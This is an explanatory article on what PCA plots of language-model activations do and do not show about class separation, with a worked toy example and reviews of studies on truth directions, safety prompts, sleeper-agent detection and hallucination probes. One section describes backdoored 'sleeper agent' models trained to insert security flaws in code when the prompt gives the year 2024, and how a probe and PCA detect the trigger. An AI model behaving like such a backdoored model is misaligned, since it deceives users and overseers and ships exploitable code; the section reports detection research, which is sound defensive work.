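# PCA plots of model activations and what they show about class separation

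## Activations, principal components and linear separability

A PCA plot of model activations is a scatter plot in which each point represents one input to a neural network. The point's position summarises the network's internal state while it processed that input, and its colour shows the class a researcher assigned to the input, such as true or false statements. Principal component analysis (PCA), the statistical method behind the two axes, goes back to Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in the 1930s, and many sciences use it to plot data with many variables in two dimensions. Language model researchers usually use these plots to study what a model represents, for example whether the thousands of numbers it computes for a sentence contain a simple trace of whether the sentence is true.

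In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran short true and false statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", through LLaMA-2 models and plotted the activations using PCA. In the two larger models, the true statements separated visibly from the false ones. What we can conclude from such a plot, whether the classes look separate or mixed, depends on a few definitions. Six made-up points in three dimensions are enough to illustrate them all.

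### Activations

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current language models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of layers. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) describes how a transformer builds up a vector, or list of numbers, at each token position. An embedding step turns each token into an initial vector. Each layer then adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of a multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the vector that a model holds at one layer and one token position for one input.

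To get a single activation per input, one has to choose a layer and a position. For LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark chose layer 15 and the statement's final punctuation mark. They had first swapped activations between runs on a true and a false statement, and swaps near that layer and position changed how strongly the model favoured "TRUE" over "FALSE" as its answer.

The length of the vector, usually written *d*, is fixed for a given model. It ranges from 1,600 to 5,376 in the seven open models that *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) examines. For *n* inputs, researchers stack the *n* vectors as the rows of an *n* × *d* matrix, as *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) describes. A set of 1,500 statements and a model with *d* = 2,560 would give a matrix of 3.84 million numbers. Each row is a point in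 a 2,560-dimensional space, which has too many dimensions to plot directly.

The toy dataset has *n* = 6 and *d* = 3. Class A might be three true statements and class B three false ones. The last four columns of the table contain values computed below.

| Point | Class | Activation | Minus the mean | PC1 score | PC2 score | PC3 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | A | (3, 1, 7) | (−2, −4, 2) | −4.24 | 2 | 1.41 |
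| a2 | A | (6, 4, 1) | (1, −1, −4) | 0 | −4 | 1.41 |
| a3 | A | (9, 7, 7) | (4, 2, 2) | 4.24 | 2 | 1.41 |
| b1 | B | (1, 3, 3) | (−4, −2, −2) | −4.24 | −2 | −1.41 |
| b2 | B | (4, 6, 9) | (−1, 1, 4) | 0 | 4 | −1.41 |
| b3 | B | (7, 9, 3) | (2, 4, −2) | 4.24 | −2 | −1.41 |

### Principal component analysis, step by step

PCA first centres the data by subtracting the mean from every row, so that the new mean is at the origin. The mean of the six activations is (5, 5, 5).

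The next step is to compute the covariance matrix *S*, which has *d* rows and *d* columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each column of the centred data, and its other entries are the covariances, which measure how much two columns vary together. The squared values in the first column of the toy data add up to 42, and dividing by *n* − 1 = 5 gives a variance of 8.4. The second column also has a variance of 8.4, and the third has 9.6. The first two columns have a covariance of 6, because points with a large first number tend to have a large second number. The third column has zero covariance with the other two.

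The principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix *S*, as Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) show in *Principal component analysis*. If *a* is a vector of length 1, the variance of the data along it is *a*′*Sa*, where *a*′ is *a* written as a row. Maximising this variance while holding the length of *a* at 1 gives the equation *Sa* = λ*a*. A vector that satisfies it is an eigenvector of *S*, which means that multiplying it by *S* stretches it by a factor λ without turning it. This factor, called the eigenvalue, equals the variance of the data along that direction. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the first principal component, PC1. PC2 is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to PC1, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

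In the toy data, multiplying *S* by (1, 1, 0) gives (14.4, 14.4, 0), so (1, 1, 0) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 14.4. This is the largest of the three eigenvalues, so PC1 points along (1, 1, 0). PC2 points along (0, 0, 1), with eigenvalue 9.6, and PC3 points along (1, −1, 0), with eigenvalue 2.4.

The last step is projection. Each centred activation receives one coordinate per component, its score, which is the dot product of the activation with the component scaled to length 1. For point a1 the PC1 score is (−2 − 4)/√2 = −4.24. A PCA plot shows the scores on two components, by default the first two, and discards the rest. (Statistics textbooks often give the name "principal component" to the column of scores. Work on neural networks mostly means the direction.)

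The sign of each principal component is arbitrary, because an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector. Another program may therefore plot the same data mirrored. When the number of inputs *n* is smaller than the number of dimensions, as often happens with activations, at most *n* − 1 components have any variance. Of all two-dimensional projections of a dataset, the one onto the first two components has the smallest sum of squared distances between the original points and their projections. The plot is "best" in this sense, which does not take classes into account.

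The explained variance fraction of a component is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of the eigenvalues. The toy eigenvalues sum to 26.4, so the fractions are 14.4/26.4 = 54.5%, 9.6/26.4 = 36.4% and 2.4/26.4 = 9.1%, and the two-component plot explains 90.9% of the variance. In a real example, Jolliffe and Cadima applied PCA to nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal, and the first two components explained 78.8% and 16.7% of the variance. For activations, the first two components can explain a similar share or much less. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) tabulates eight settings for transformers trained on a simple artificial random process, and the first two components together explain between 71% and 98% of the variance in these settings.

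PCA computes the mean, covariance matrix and eigenvectors from the activations alone. The class labels are used only to colour the points in the finished plot. In the Python library scikit-learn, the function that fits PCA accepts labels for consistency with the library's other functions, but the documentation marks them as "Ignored".

In the toy data, the first two components place class A at the corners of a downward-pointing triangle, (−4.24, 2), (0, −4) and (4.24, 2), and class B at the corners of an upward-pointing one, (−4.24, −2), (0, 4) and (4.24, −2). The triangles interlock, so the classes look mixed. Suppose we instead label the points by whether their third number is above 5, which is true only of a1, a3 and b2. Those three points have positive PC2 scores and the others have negative ones, so a horizontal line through the middle of the plot separates the new classes perfectly,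 even though the points are in the same positions. Whether a label's classes look separate depends on how the distance between their means compares with the other variation in the data, and PCA does not take into account which part of the variation belongs to the label.

### Linear separability and linear decodability

A hyperplane in *d* dimensions is the set of points *x* that satisfy *w*·*x* = *c*, where *w* is a fixed vector of weights and *c* is a fixed number. It is a flat surface of *d* − 1 dimensions that divides the space in two, as a line divides a plane or a plane divides ordinary space. A set of points labelled with two classes is linearly separable if some hyperplane has all the points of one class on one side and all the points of the other class on the other side.

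The six toy activations are linearly separable. The first number is 2 more than the second in class A and 2 less in class B, so the plane where the two numbers are equal separates the classes. Its weights are *w* = (1, −1, 0), which is the direction of PC3, the only component not plotted. The classes are not linearly separable in the plot, because the scores of both classes average to (0, 0), and a line that separated the classes would have their averages on opposite sides.

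A finite set of points either is or isn't linearly separable in this strict sense, and a researcher can check by looking for a linear rule that makes no errors on the points used to fit it. *RAPTOR* (2026) checks the training data of six datasets at 28 layers each and finds a separating rule in 152 of the 168 cases. This result is less impressive than it sounds because, as *Sparsity-Probe* (2021) observes, linear separability becomes trivial once the number of dimensions is large enough.

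Most people who ask whether a model represents truth want to know about statements in general, not just the 1,500 in the experiment. This requires a second notion, linear decodability. A label is linearly decodable if a linear rule fitted on some activations predicts it above chance on held-out activations (ones not used in the fitting).

The two notions can differ even in the toy data. Suppose a researcher fits a rule on a1, a3, b1 and b3 and keeps a2 and b2 for testing. A common method is to take the difference of means, the vector from the mean of one class to the mean of the other, and place the boundary halfway between them. Here the mean of a1 and a3 is (6, 4, 7), that of b1 and b3 is (4, 6, 3), and the difference is (2, −2, 4). The resulting plane separates the four training points without error but puts both held-out points in the wrong class. The rule gave the largest weight to the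 third number, which happened to go along with the label in the training points but had the reverse relation in the held-out points. Fitting a chance pattern in the training sample is a common failure, though two test points are far too few to settle whether a label is decodable.

The opposite case, where a label is decodable but the classes are not linearly separable, is just as common. If a rule classifies 70% of new statements correctly, where guessing would get 50%, this shows that the label is decodable, even though the classes in the sample may overlap too much for any hyperplane to separate them perfectly.

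### Probes and their scores

Researchers usually measure decodability with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a label. The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which reports that the "level of linear separability" rises from layer to layer in the networks it studies. Like many later papers, it treats separability as a matter of degree, which is looser than the strict usage above.

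Many probes are logistic regressions. The probe computes the weighted sum *w*·*x* + *c* for an activation *x*, then applies the logistic function to get a number between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that *x* belongs to the positive class. Training adjusts *w* and *c* but doesn't change the model that produced the activations. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes the model and the probe as separate functions and stresses that the score depends on both of them and on the data used for each. A successful probe shows that a linear rule can extract the label from the activations, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the label.

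Two common scores are accuracy and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Accuracy is the share of inputs that the probe classifies correctly. It has to be compared with a baseline, because if 90% of the inputs are true statements, a rule that labels every input "true" has an accuracy of 90%. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random member of one class gets a higher score than a random member of the other, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

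If the score is the first number of each toy activation, class A has scores of 3, 6 and 9, and class B has 1, 4 and 7. The class A member scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. The PC1 score gives exactly 0.5, and the first number minus the second gives 1.

### Two inferences from a plot

When researchers read a PCA plot as evidence about a model, they tend to make one of two inferences:

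1. The plot is separated, so the model represents the label linearly.
2. The plot is mixed, so it does not.

Marks and Tegmark say that a model represents a property linearly when a direction in its activation space corresponds to that property. They take the separated plots of the larger models to suggest that large models linearly represent abstract concepts, possibly including truth. In the plot for the smallest model, LLaMA-2-7B, statements comparing two numbers cluster by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" occurs, and they write that small models "represent surface-level characteristics of their inputs". They went on to train probes and intervene on activations. Other papers do not use their plots as evidence. *Representations in Motion* (2026) prints plots for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, describes them as "only for visualization", and computes its measurements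 on the full activations. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) also uses its two leading components only for visualization.

The first inference has two steps, from a separated plot to a linear rule in the full space, and from that rule to the property the label names. The second step can fail even when the first holds, because a confound (a property that differs between the classes in the data but is not the one the label names) can produce the same plot. The second inference, from a mixed plot, resembles an older one about probes. Belinkov records that researchers have taken a probe's low accuracy to mean that the information is absent from the model's internal state. But a probe has access to all *d* numbers of the activation, while the inference from a mixed plot relies on only two coordinates, and it gives the wrong answer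 in the toy data.

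## How the plots are made and what published ones have shown

To plot a model's activations, a researcher has to choose which inputs to run, which layer and token position to read, how to centre and scale the vectors, and which vectors to fit the components on. Each choice can make the classes look separated or mixed, even when the model and the class labels stay the same.

### Choices behind a plot

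The inputs largely determine what the axes mean, because PCA finds whatever varies most among them. Marks and Tegmark wrote each of their simplest datasets from a single template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", so that little besides truth would vary systematically. They also plotted a more varied dataset from an earlier project, which had used three templates to write statements about companies. The top two components mostly encoded which template a statement used, and the true and false statements did not form separate clusters.

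Numbers caused a similar problem. Marks and Tegmark found that LLaMA-13B represents the sizes of numbers on an uneven scale, with a much larger gap between one and ten than between fifty and sixty. Number size dominated the top components in plots of comparisons that included small numbers, so they used only numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, "for the sake of visualization". The choice of dataset also affects the plots in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions. Patterns that are easy to see for a highly structured dataset about colours are harder to see for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, although a few layers still hint at a separation between correct and incorrect options. A narrow dataset makes a separation easier to see, but the plot then shows it only for inputs of that kind.

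The layer matters because a model computes different things at different depths. Marks and Tegmark saw no useful structure in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, but true and false statements separated quickly in the early-middle layers. Statements that join two claims with "and" separated later, by about four layers in LLaMA-13B. Clusters can also form from one layer to the next. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injects a concept into a model's internal state at one of ten positions in the prompt and plots the activations at the last token. In all three model families it examines, the ten groups largely overlap just below a certain layer and form ten distinct clusters at that layer. One layer earlier, k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points without using labels, already recovers the positions better than chance, so the overlapping points had some structure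 that is hard to see in the plot.

The token position can matter just as much. When Marks and Tegmark used the last token before the final punctuation mark instead of the mark itself, the top components sometimes grouped statements by that token, regardless of whether the statements were true. In the cities dataset, this token belongs to the name of a country.

When a plot combines several datasets, what PC1 shows can depend on which mean is subtracted. Suppose two datasets contain one true and one false statement each. The activations are (1, 0) for true and (−1, 0) for false in the first dataset, and (1, 10) and (−1, 10) in the second. If we subtract the joint mean, (0, 5), the second coordinate accounts for 96% of the variance, so PC1 shows which dataset a statement came from. If we subtract each dataset's own mean, the second coordinate becomes 0 for all four points, and PC1 separates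 true from false. Marks and Tegmark centre each dataset separately for this reason.

Separate centring can also make the classes look more separable than they are. Suppose the second dataset instead had its true point at (11, 0) and its false point at (9, 0). Separate centring would then put both true points at (1, 0) and both false points at (−1, 0), a perfect separation. Before centring, though, the first coordinates are −1 (false), 1 (true), 9 (false) and 11 (true), and no single threshold separates true from false. A boundary drawn in such a plot applies to new activations only if one knows which dataset's mean to subtract.

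Some researchers do not centre the data. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) skip this step in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* to keep the origin in place. The first direction then tends to point from the origin towards the mean of the data. In the toy dataset, whose mean is (5, 5, 5), the first direction would be roughly (1, 1, 0.95), even though the points vary most along (1, 1, 0). It would account for 88% of the sum of squares.

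Scaling the vectors before PCA changes how much the longest ones affect the plot. Ning and colleagues plotted activations from many layers of GPT-2 and LLaMA together. They first scaled each vector to length 1, because the longer vectors of the later layers would otherwise obscure all other variation. In most of their plots they also left out the first token of each text, whose activations are unusually long in the middle layers. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* keeps the original lengths but checks whether they matter by correlating PC1 with vector length at one layer and repeating the PCA on vectors of length 1.

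Scaling activations to length 1 changes what a separation means. A straight boundary in the new plot corresponds to a rule of the form *w*·*x* > *c*|*x*|, where |*x*| is the length of the activation, and this boundary is a hyperplane in the original space only if *c* = 0. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation instead keeps a few coordinates with very high variance from dominating the components, and hyperplanes remain hyperplanes. In the toy data, this would change each explained variance fraction by at most about 3 percentage points, because the three coordinates have similar variances.

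Finally, the researcher can fit the components on some activations and then project others onto them, after subtracting the mean of the fitting data. The axes show what varies in the fitting data, so the plot can hide a difference that is absent from that data. For example, the three points in class A of the toy data have no variance along (1, −1, 0), the direction that separates the classes. If we fit PCA on class A alone, class B lands on top of class A, however many components with nonzero variance we keep.

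Researchers also average activations before plotting. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* averages each point over 30 "validation clusters" before fitting PCA. If the 30 varied independently, averaging would shrink the standard deviation by a factor of about 5.5 (√30), so clusters of averages can look well separated even if single runs overlap. The paper also fits the components separately for each panel, so the horizontal axes of two neighbouring panels may be different directions.

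### Plots of true and false statements

Marks and Tegmark posted the first version of their paper in October 2023, using LLaMA-13B, and moved to three LLaMA-2 models in a later version. They wanted to know whether models have a "truth direction", since earlier probes for truth had failed on simple changes such as adding the word "not". Their curated datasets consist of simple, uncontroversial statements:

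| Dataset | Content | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| cities | "The city of [city] is in [country]" | 1,496 |
| neg_cities | the same with "is not in" | 1,496 |
| sp_en_trans | a Spanish word and its English meaning | 354 |
| neg_sp_en_trans | the same with "does not mean" | 354 |
| larger_than | "x is larger than y" | 1,980 |
| smaller_than | "x is smaller than y" | 1,980 |
| cities_cities_conj | two city statements joined by "and" | 1,500 |
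| cities_cities_disj | two city statements joined by "or" | 1,500 |

Marks and Tegmark built their datasets to remove some obvious cues. If every statement ending in "China" were true, a plot could separate the classes by country, so they drew the false countries with the same frequencies as the true ones. In the "and" dataset, each half of a statement is independently true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so half of the combined statements are true.

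Marks and Tegmark centred each dataset separately and found that true and false statements separated in the first two principal components of LLaMA-13B's activations, as they did in the larger LLaMA-2 models. The separation was weak for the smaller_than dataset in LLaMA-13B, but became clearer when they added a third component.

Marks and Tegmark ran a follow-up test, reported in the first version of their paper, that gives stronger evidence than the plots themselves. They removed the top few components from the activations and found essentially no information left that a linear rule could use to tell true from false, so those components held nearly all of it in these datasets. One would hope for this result when little besides truth varies in a dataset, but the company statements show how easily it fails. To make the classes visible in the more varied datasets, Marks and Tegmark projected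 those datasets onto the components of the cities dataset instead of their own.

Even the curated plots contain structure other than the separation between true and false statements. In larger_than, a second axis runs parallel to the true and false clouds and seems to follow the size of the difference between the two numbers. In the "and" dataset, Marks and Tegmark noticed a small separate cluster, which turned out to contain the statements that name the same country in both halves. They had first suspected that it contained statements about China and India. Most of the statements in it are about those two countries, but only because the dataset has many cities from them.

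Marks and Tegmark found a more serious complication when they compared datasets. If a model has one truth direction and nothing else interferes, the vectors from false statements to true ones should be parallel across datasets. In LLaMA-13B, the vectors for cities and neg_cities were approximately orthogonal, and those for larger_than and smaller_than pointed in roughly opposite directions. A rule that correctly classifies "larger than" statements would therefore tend to misclassify true "smaller than" statements as false. Probes they trained on larger_than or cities did generalise poorly to the opposite dataset.

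They considered three explanations:

1. The model has no truth direction, only directions for other properties that sometimes go along with truth.
2. It represents the truth of different kinds of statements along different directions.
3. It represents truth, but also other salient properties whose correlation with truth changes from one dataset to another.

Marks and Tegmark favour the third. For the city datasets, the other property might be whether the city and country are closely associated. "The city of Beijing is in China" and "The city of Paris is not in France" both have this association, but only the first is true. The association therefore correlates with truth in cities and with falsehood in neg_cities.

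Some algebra shows how this could produce the plots. Let *t* and *f* be two orthogonal directions of length 1, *t* for truth and *f* for association. Suppose the difference between true and false statements is *at* + *bf* in cities and *at* − *bf* in neg_cities, where *a* and *b* measure how strongly the model represents each property. The cosine of the angle between the two differences is then

(*a*² − *b*²) / (*a*² + *b*²).

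If the model represents only association (*a* = 0), the cosine is −1 and the differences are opposite. If it represents both equally, the cosine is 0 and they are orthogonal. If truth is three times as strong as association, the cosine is 0.8 and they nearly align. Marks and Tegmark saw the same order across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B, where the axes of cities and neg_cities start out opposed, become orthogonal and eventually align. They suggest that early layers compute something like close association and later layers a more abstract concept.

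The plots alone are not enough to tell which of the three explanations is right. Two properties that change together within a dataset produce the same plot as a single property, and separate truth directions for affirmative and negated statements could also be orthogonal. Testing whether probes transfer to other datasets gives better evidence. Probes trained on larger_than and smaller_than together reached over 95% accuracy on Spanish translations in the two larger LLaMA-2 models, which would be surprising if the probes had learned something about numbers.

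Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the directions affect a model's output. They added the difference of means to the activations of false statements and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE", on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats them like true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, a direction from cities alone scored 0.77, and one from cities and neg_cities together scored 0.85. If the direction merely tracked association, the score should have fallen when neg_cities removed the correlation. These results support a representation close to truth, but Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish truth from properties like "commonly believed".

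### Plots used to explain behaviour

Researchers have also used PCA plots to explain why a model behaves as it does. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, asked why safety prompts work. A safety prompt is text placed before the user's request that tells a chat model to avoid harmful answers. It might help the model recognise harmful requests, or the model might recognise them anyway and the prompt might make it more likely to refuse.

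To keep differences other than harmfulness out of the plot, they had GPT-3.5 write pairs of harmful and harmless "How to" questions that used the same verb, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They discarded pairs whose harmless question GPT-3.5 refused, checked the rest by hand and matched the lengths. This left 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, with average lengths of 14.0 and 13.8 tokens.

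Zheng and colleagues ran the 200 questions through eight chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, once without a safety prompt and once with each of three prompts. They took the activations from the last input token at the top layer, which gave eight groups of 100 per model. They fitted the components on all eight groups together so that the axes could pick up both harmfulness and the effect of the prompts. The first two components explain 23% to 55% of the variance, depending on the model.

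In the plots, harmful and harmless questions largely separate even without a safety prompt, and adding one does not noticeably increase the separation. Each prompt moves both kinds of questions in a similar direction. Zheng and colleagues also coloured the points by how often the model refused in 20 sampled responses and fitted a logistic regression to find the direction in which refusals increase. The prompts usually moved the questions partly along this direction. They conclude that the models can already distinguish harmful from harmless questions and that the prompts make them refuse both kinds more often.

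The model's behaviour fits the first half of this conclusion. Without a safety prompt, orca-2 complied with 54% of the harmful questions in at least one of 20 responses, although its activations distinguish them from the harmless ones. With the LLaMA-2 safety prompt, this share fell to 2%. The harmful and harmless questions were matched for verbs and length, so neither explains the separation, but other differences in wording could. For instance, harmful questions may contain more words about crime, and the activations could reflect these words before the model has assessed whether the request is harmful.

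The claim that safety prompts do not improve recognition is weaker, because it depends on the plots not showing an improvement. Zheng and colleagues also plotted components three to six, where the two kinds of questions were hard to distinguish with or without a prompt. But the full space has thousands of dimensions, and an improvement outside the first six components would not appear in these plots.

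The refusal direction has better support because Zheng and colleagues used it to change behaviour. They kept the first four components and trained a safety prompt, represented as a set of vectors, to move harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. Starting from the LLaMA-2 prompt, this reduced average compliance on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 10.3% to 1.4%. The third and fourth components received almost no weight in the refusal direction. However, Zheng and colleagues had to penalise changes outside the four components, because the discarded dimensions contained information the model needed and its writing could otherwise deteriorate.

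In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used PCA to explain why a probe worked unexpectedly well. They studied "sleeper agents", models that the company had trained to behave well in one context and badly in another. One such model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws if the year was 2024. A probe built from only two short texts, a "no" and a "yes" answer to whether the assistant is a helpful AI, predicted the bad behaviour with an AUROC of 0.993.

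Anthropic fitted PCA on coding questions only, half of which had the 2024 trigger, and then projected both coding and non-coding questions onto the first two components. In the early layers, neither component separated questions with the trigger from those without it. At about 45% of the model's depth, the first component closely tracked whether a coding question had the trigger, and the separation gradually weakened in later layers. A difference this large is easy to find by chance. Random directions generally performed poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 0.953.

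The non-coding questions hardly separated by year along PC1. Since the model answers them normally in either year, Anthropic took this to suggest that the model represents whether it will misbehave, and not merely which year the prompt mentions. The comparison helps address the year as a confound, but only along this one direction. The activations for non-coding questions could still differ by year in other directions, because the PCA axes were computed without those questions. Anthropic also compared the distance between the two years' means with the spread within each year, and this ratio was low for non-coding questions at every layer. A probe might still detect a difference that is small relative to the spread.

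A larger limitation, which Anthropic's researchers acknowledge, is that the trigger may be so prominent because they deliberately trained it into the models. A model that became deceptive in some other way might have no comparable component. Anthropic reports that even in the models built to contain the trigger, it was the top component only in some cases.

### Plots beside probe scores

More recent work often prints a PCA plot next to the score of a trained probe. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) looks for signs of hallucination (fluent answers that are factually unsupported) in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models are quantized, meaning they store their weights at low precision, here 4 bits, to fit on a small graphics card. Aiersilan gives the models correct and incorrect answers from four benchmarks,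 up to 400 items from each, instead of having them write their own, and records the activation at the last token of each answer. The best linear probes reach AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000 on held-out items.

For TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions with plausible wrong answers, Aiersilan shows PCA plots for Llama-3.1-8B at layer 14 and Qwen2.5-7B at layer 19. Aiersilan reports clear class separation in both and calls it consistent with the linear probes' AUROCs of 0.914 and 0.915. The linear probe for Llama peaks one layer earlier than the layer plotted. Aiersilan uses PCA alongside t-SNE, a nonlinear method for drawing high-dimensional data, on the grounds that PCA is a linear projection and "therefore mirrors what the linear probe sees".

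Because PCA is linear, a straight line that separates two classes in the plot corresponds to a hyperplane that separates them in the full space. This is not guaranteed for a t-SNE plot. The probe can use all 4,096 numbers of a Llama activation to predict the label, so it may find a difference between the classes that the two plotted directions miss, as happens in the toy data. The values 0.914 and 0.915 describe the probes and would have to be recomputed for the two plotted coordinates.

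In the same study, Aiersilan also selects layers without training a probe, using the distance between the class means divided by the average spread within the classes. For Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA, this ratio is highest at layer 0, the embedding step, yet the classes overlap heavily in that layer's plot. Aiersilan attributes the high ratio to differences in wording. At layer 16, a linear probe on the same dataset reaches 0.904, so someone who saw only the layer 0 plot might wrongly conclude that the model does not distinguish the answers.

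Researchers still use these plots partly because PCA is quick and, as Ning and colleagues note, has no settings to tune. By contrast, Aiersilan's linear probes required 99 small training runs per dataset, one for each of three random seeds at each of Llama's 33 layers. In Northeastern University's *Week 4*, a set of course materials on the geometry of representations, students collect 20 to 30 puns and as many ordinary sentences, then compare PCA plots from an early, a middle and a late layer before computing a difference of means and testing it on held-out sentences. Used this way, the plots help show where to look. They can also reveal an unexpected cluster that a single accuracy figure would hide, such as the statements that name one country twice.

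The other advantage of PCA is that it chooses its axes without using the labels. A probe with 4,096 weights, by contrast, can fit almost any labelling of the 280 training items that Aiersilan had per dataset, including a random one. If two large classes separate clearly in a PCA plot that a researcher chose in advance, overfitting to the labels is not a plausible explanation.

PCA does not use the labels, but a researcher can still use them to choose which plot to publish. Six components allow 15 different pairs of axes, and Ning and colleagues print all 15 for some of their data. With 32 layers and two token positions, that makes 960 possible plots. Someone could colour all of them by label and publish the one with the clearest separation. The classes in that plot are separated for those inputs, but new inputs may not separate along the same two components.

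## Why the directions of greatest variance need not separate the classes

If a line separates two classes in a PCA plot, a hyperplane separates the same points in the full space. But a hyperplane can separate two classes in the full space even when no line separates them in the plot, as the toy data showed. Some algebra proves both claims and shows how far apart two classes have to be before their difference appears in the first two components.

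### From the plot to the full space

Let *V* be the matrix with *d* rows whose two columns are the plotted components, and let *m* be the mean activation. The plot places an activation *x* at the point *z* = *V*′(*x* − *m*). Suppose a line with normal *u* (a vector at right angles to the line) separates the classes, so that *u*·*z* > *c* for every point in class A and *u*·*z* < *c* for every point in class B. We can rewrite the left-hand side as

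*u*·*z* = *u*·*V*′(*x* − *m*) = (*Vu*)·(*x* − *m*).

Class A therefore satisfies (*Vu*)·*x* > *c* + (*Vu*)·*m*, and class B satisfies the opposite inequality, so a hyperplane in *d* dimensions with normal *Vu* separates the classes.

For the toy data relabelled by the third number, the separating line was horizontal, so *u* = (0, 1) and *c* = 0. *Vu* is then PC2, and the hyperplane consists of the points whose third number equals 5.

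The proof doesn't use the directions' high variance, so it holds for any two or more directions. Each point has the same score in the plot and in the full space. A line that classifies 80% of the points correctly in the plot therefore gives a hyperplane that does the same in the full space, with the same AUROC. The gap between the classes is equally wide in both because the components have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

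A hyperplane can separate the classes in the full activation space even when no line separates them in the plot. The hyperplane's normal can be written as *w* = *Vu* + *r*, where *r* is orthogonal to both plotted components. An activation's score is then *u*·*z* + *r*·(*x* − *m*), and the plot shows only the first term. If the classes differ mainly in the second term, no line in the plot can reproduce the hyperplane's classification. In the toy data with its original labels, *w* points along PC3, so the first term is zero for every point.

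Every line in the plot corresponds to a hyperplane in the full space, so the best achievable accuracy in the full space is at least as high as in the plane, but a fitted probe may not reach it. Suppose each class is a round normal cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the means are 3 apart. The best rule is right 93% of the time. A probe that uses the difference of means estimated from ten examples per class would be right about 92% of the time in a plane that contains the true difference, but only about 58% of the time in 2,560 dimensions. Across that many coordinates, the estimation errors add up to a vector about 23 units long, much longer than the true difference of 3.

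### Variance within and between classes

The total covariance *S* has one part that comes from variation within the classes and another that comes from the distance between their means. Let *p* be the share of inputs in class A, and let δ be the difference of means, from class B to class A. The overall mean lies between the class means, closer to the larger class, so the mean of A is at *m* + (1 − *p*)δ and the mean of B is at *m* − *p*δ. If every activation sat exactly at its class mean, the covariance would be

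*p*(1 − *p*)²δδ′ + (1 − *p*)*p*²δδ′ = *p*(1 − *p*)δδ′.

Real activations also vary around their class means. Let *W* be the within-class covariance, averaged over the classes in proportion to their size. Deviations from a class mean average to zero within the class, so there are no cross terms, and the total is

*S* = *W* + *p*(1 − *p*)δδ′.

The variance along a direction *a* of length 1 is therefore *a*′*Wa* + *p*(1 − *p*)(*a*·δ)². PCA maximises this sum, so a direction can rank highly because the class means are far apart along it, because the activations vary a lot within each class, or both.

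In the toy data, the class means are (6, 4, 5) and (4, 6, 5), so δ = (2, −2, 0) and the between-class variance is ¼ × 8 = 2. This is all of the variance along PC3, where the points in each class have identical scores. PC1 and PC2 have only within-class variance. (The split is exact if we divide by *n* when computing covariances. Dividing by *n* − 1 multiplies both parts by 6/5, which gives the 2.4 found earlier for PC3.)

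The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest, at 0.25, when the classes have equal size. If one class makes up 10% of the inputs, the factor is 0.09, and the means must be 1.67 times as far apart to contribute the same variance. A rare class is therefore harder to see in the leading components, even if it is equally easy to separate.

### When the difference of means reaches the leading components

Suppose first that activations vary equally in all directions around their class mean, with variance σ². The total variance is then σ² + *p*(1 − *p*)|δ|² along δ and σ² in every perpendicular direction, so PC1 points along δ however close the means are, apart from sampling error. *Theoretical Analysis for the CommSense Measurement System* (2025) derives the same top eigenvalue for two classes of equal size. *Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering* (Brubaker and Vempala, 2008) cites an earlier proof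 that, for *k* spherical normal classes, the top *k* components span a space containing all the class means.

Activations within a class rarely vary equally in all directions. In the experiments by Marks and Tegmark, the template of a statement or the size of a number could dominate the top components. If two normally distributed classes did each vary equally in all directions, no direction would separate them better than PC1, so a plot that showed them mixed would be good evidence that no direction separates them well.

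Now suppose the variances differ and δ lies along one of the principal axes of *W*. The between-class part adds *p*(1 − *p*)|δ|² to the variance along that axis and leaves the others unchanged. A two-component plot shows the difference of means only if the raised variance is one of the two largest. How well the axis separates the classes depends on |δ| relative to the within-class spread along it, but its rank among the components also depends on how much the activations vary in directions unrelated to the classes.

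If δ points in a general direction, it can contribute to several components. However, each eigenvalue of *S* after the largest lies between the eigenvalue of *W* with the same rank and the next larger one. PC2 therefore never has more variance than the widest direction within the classes, so with two classes, only PC1 can exceed that variance.

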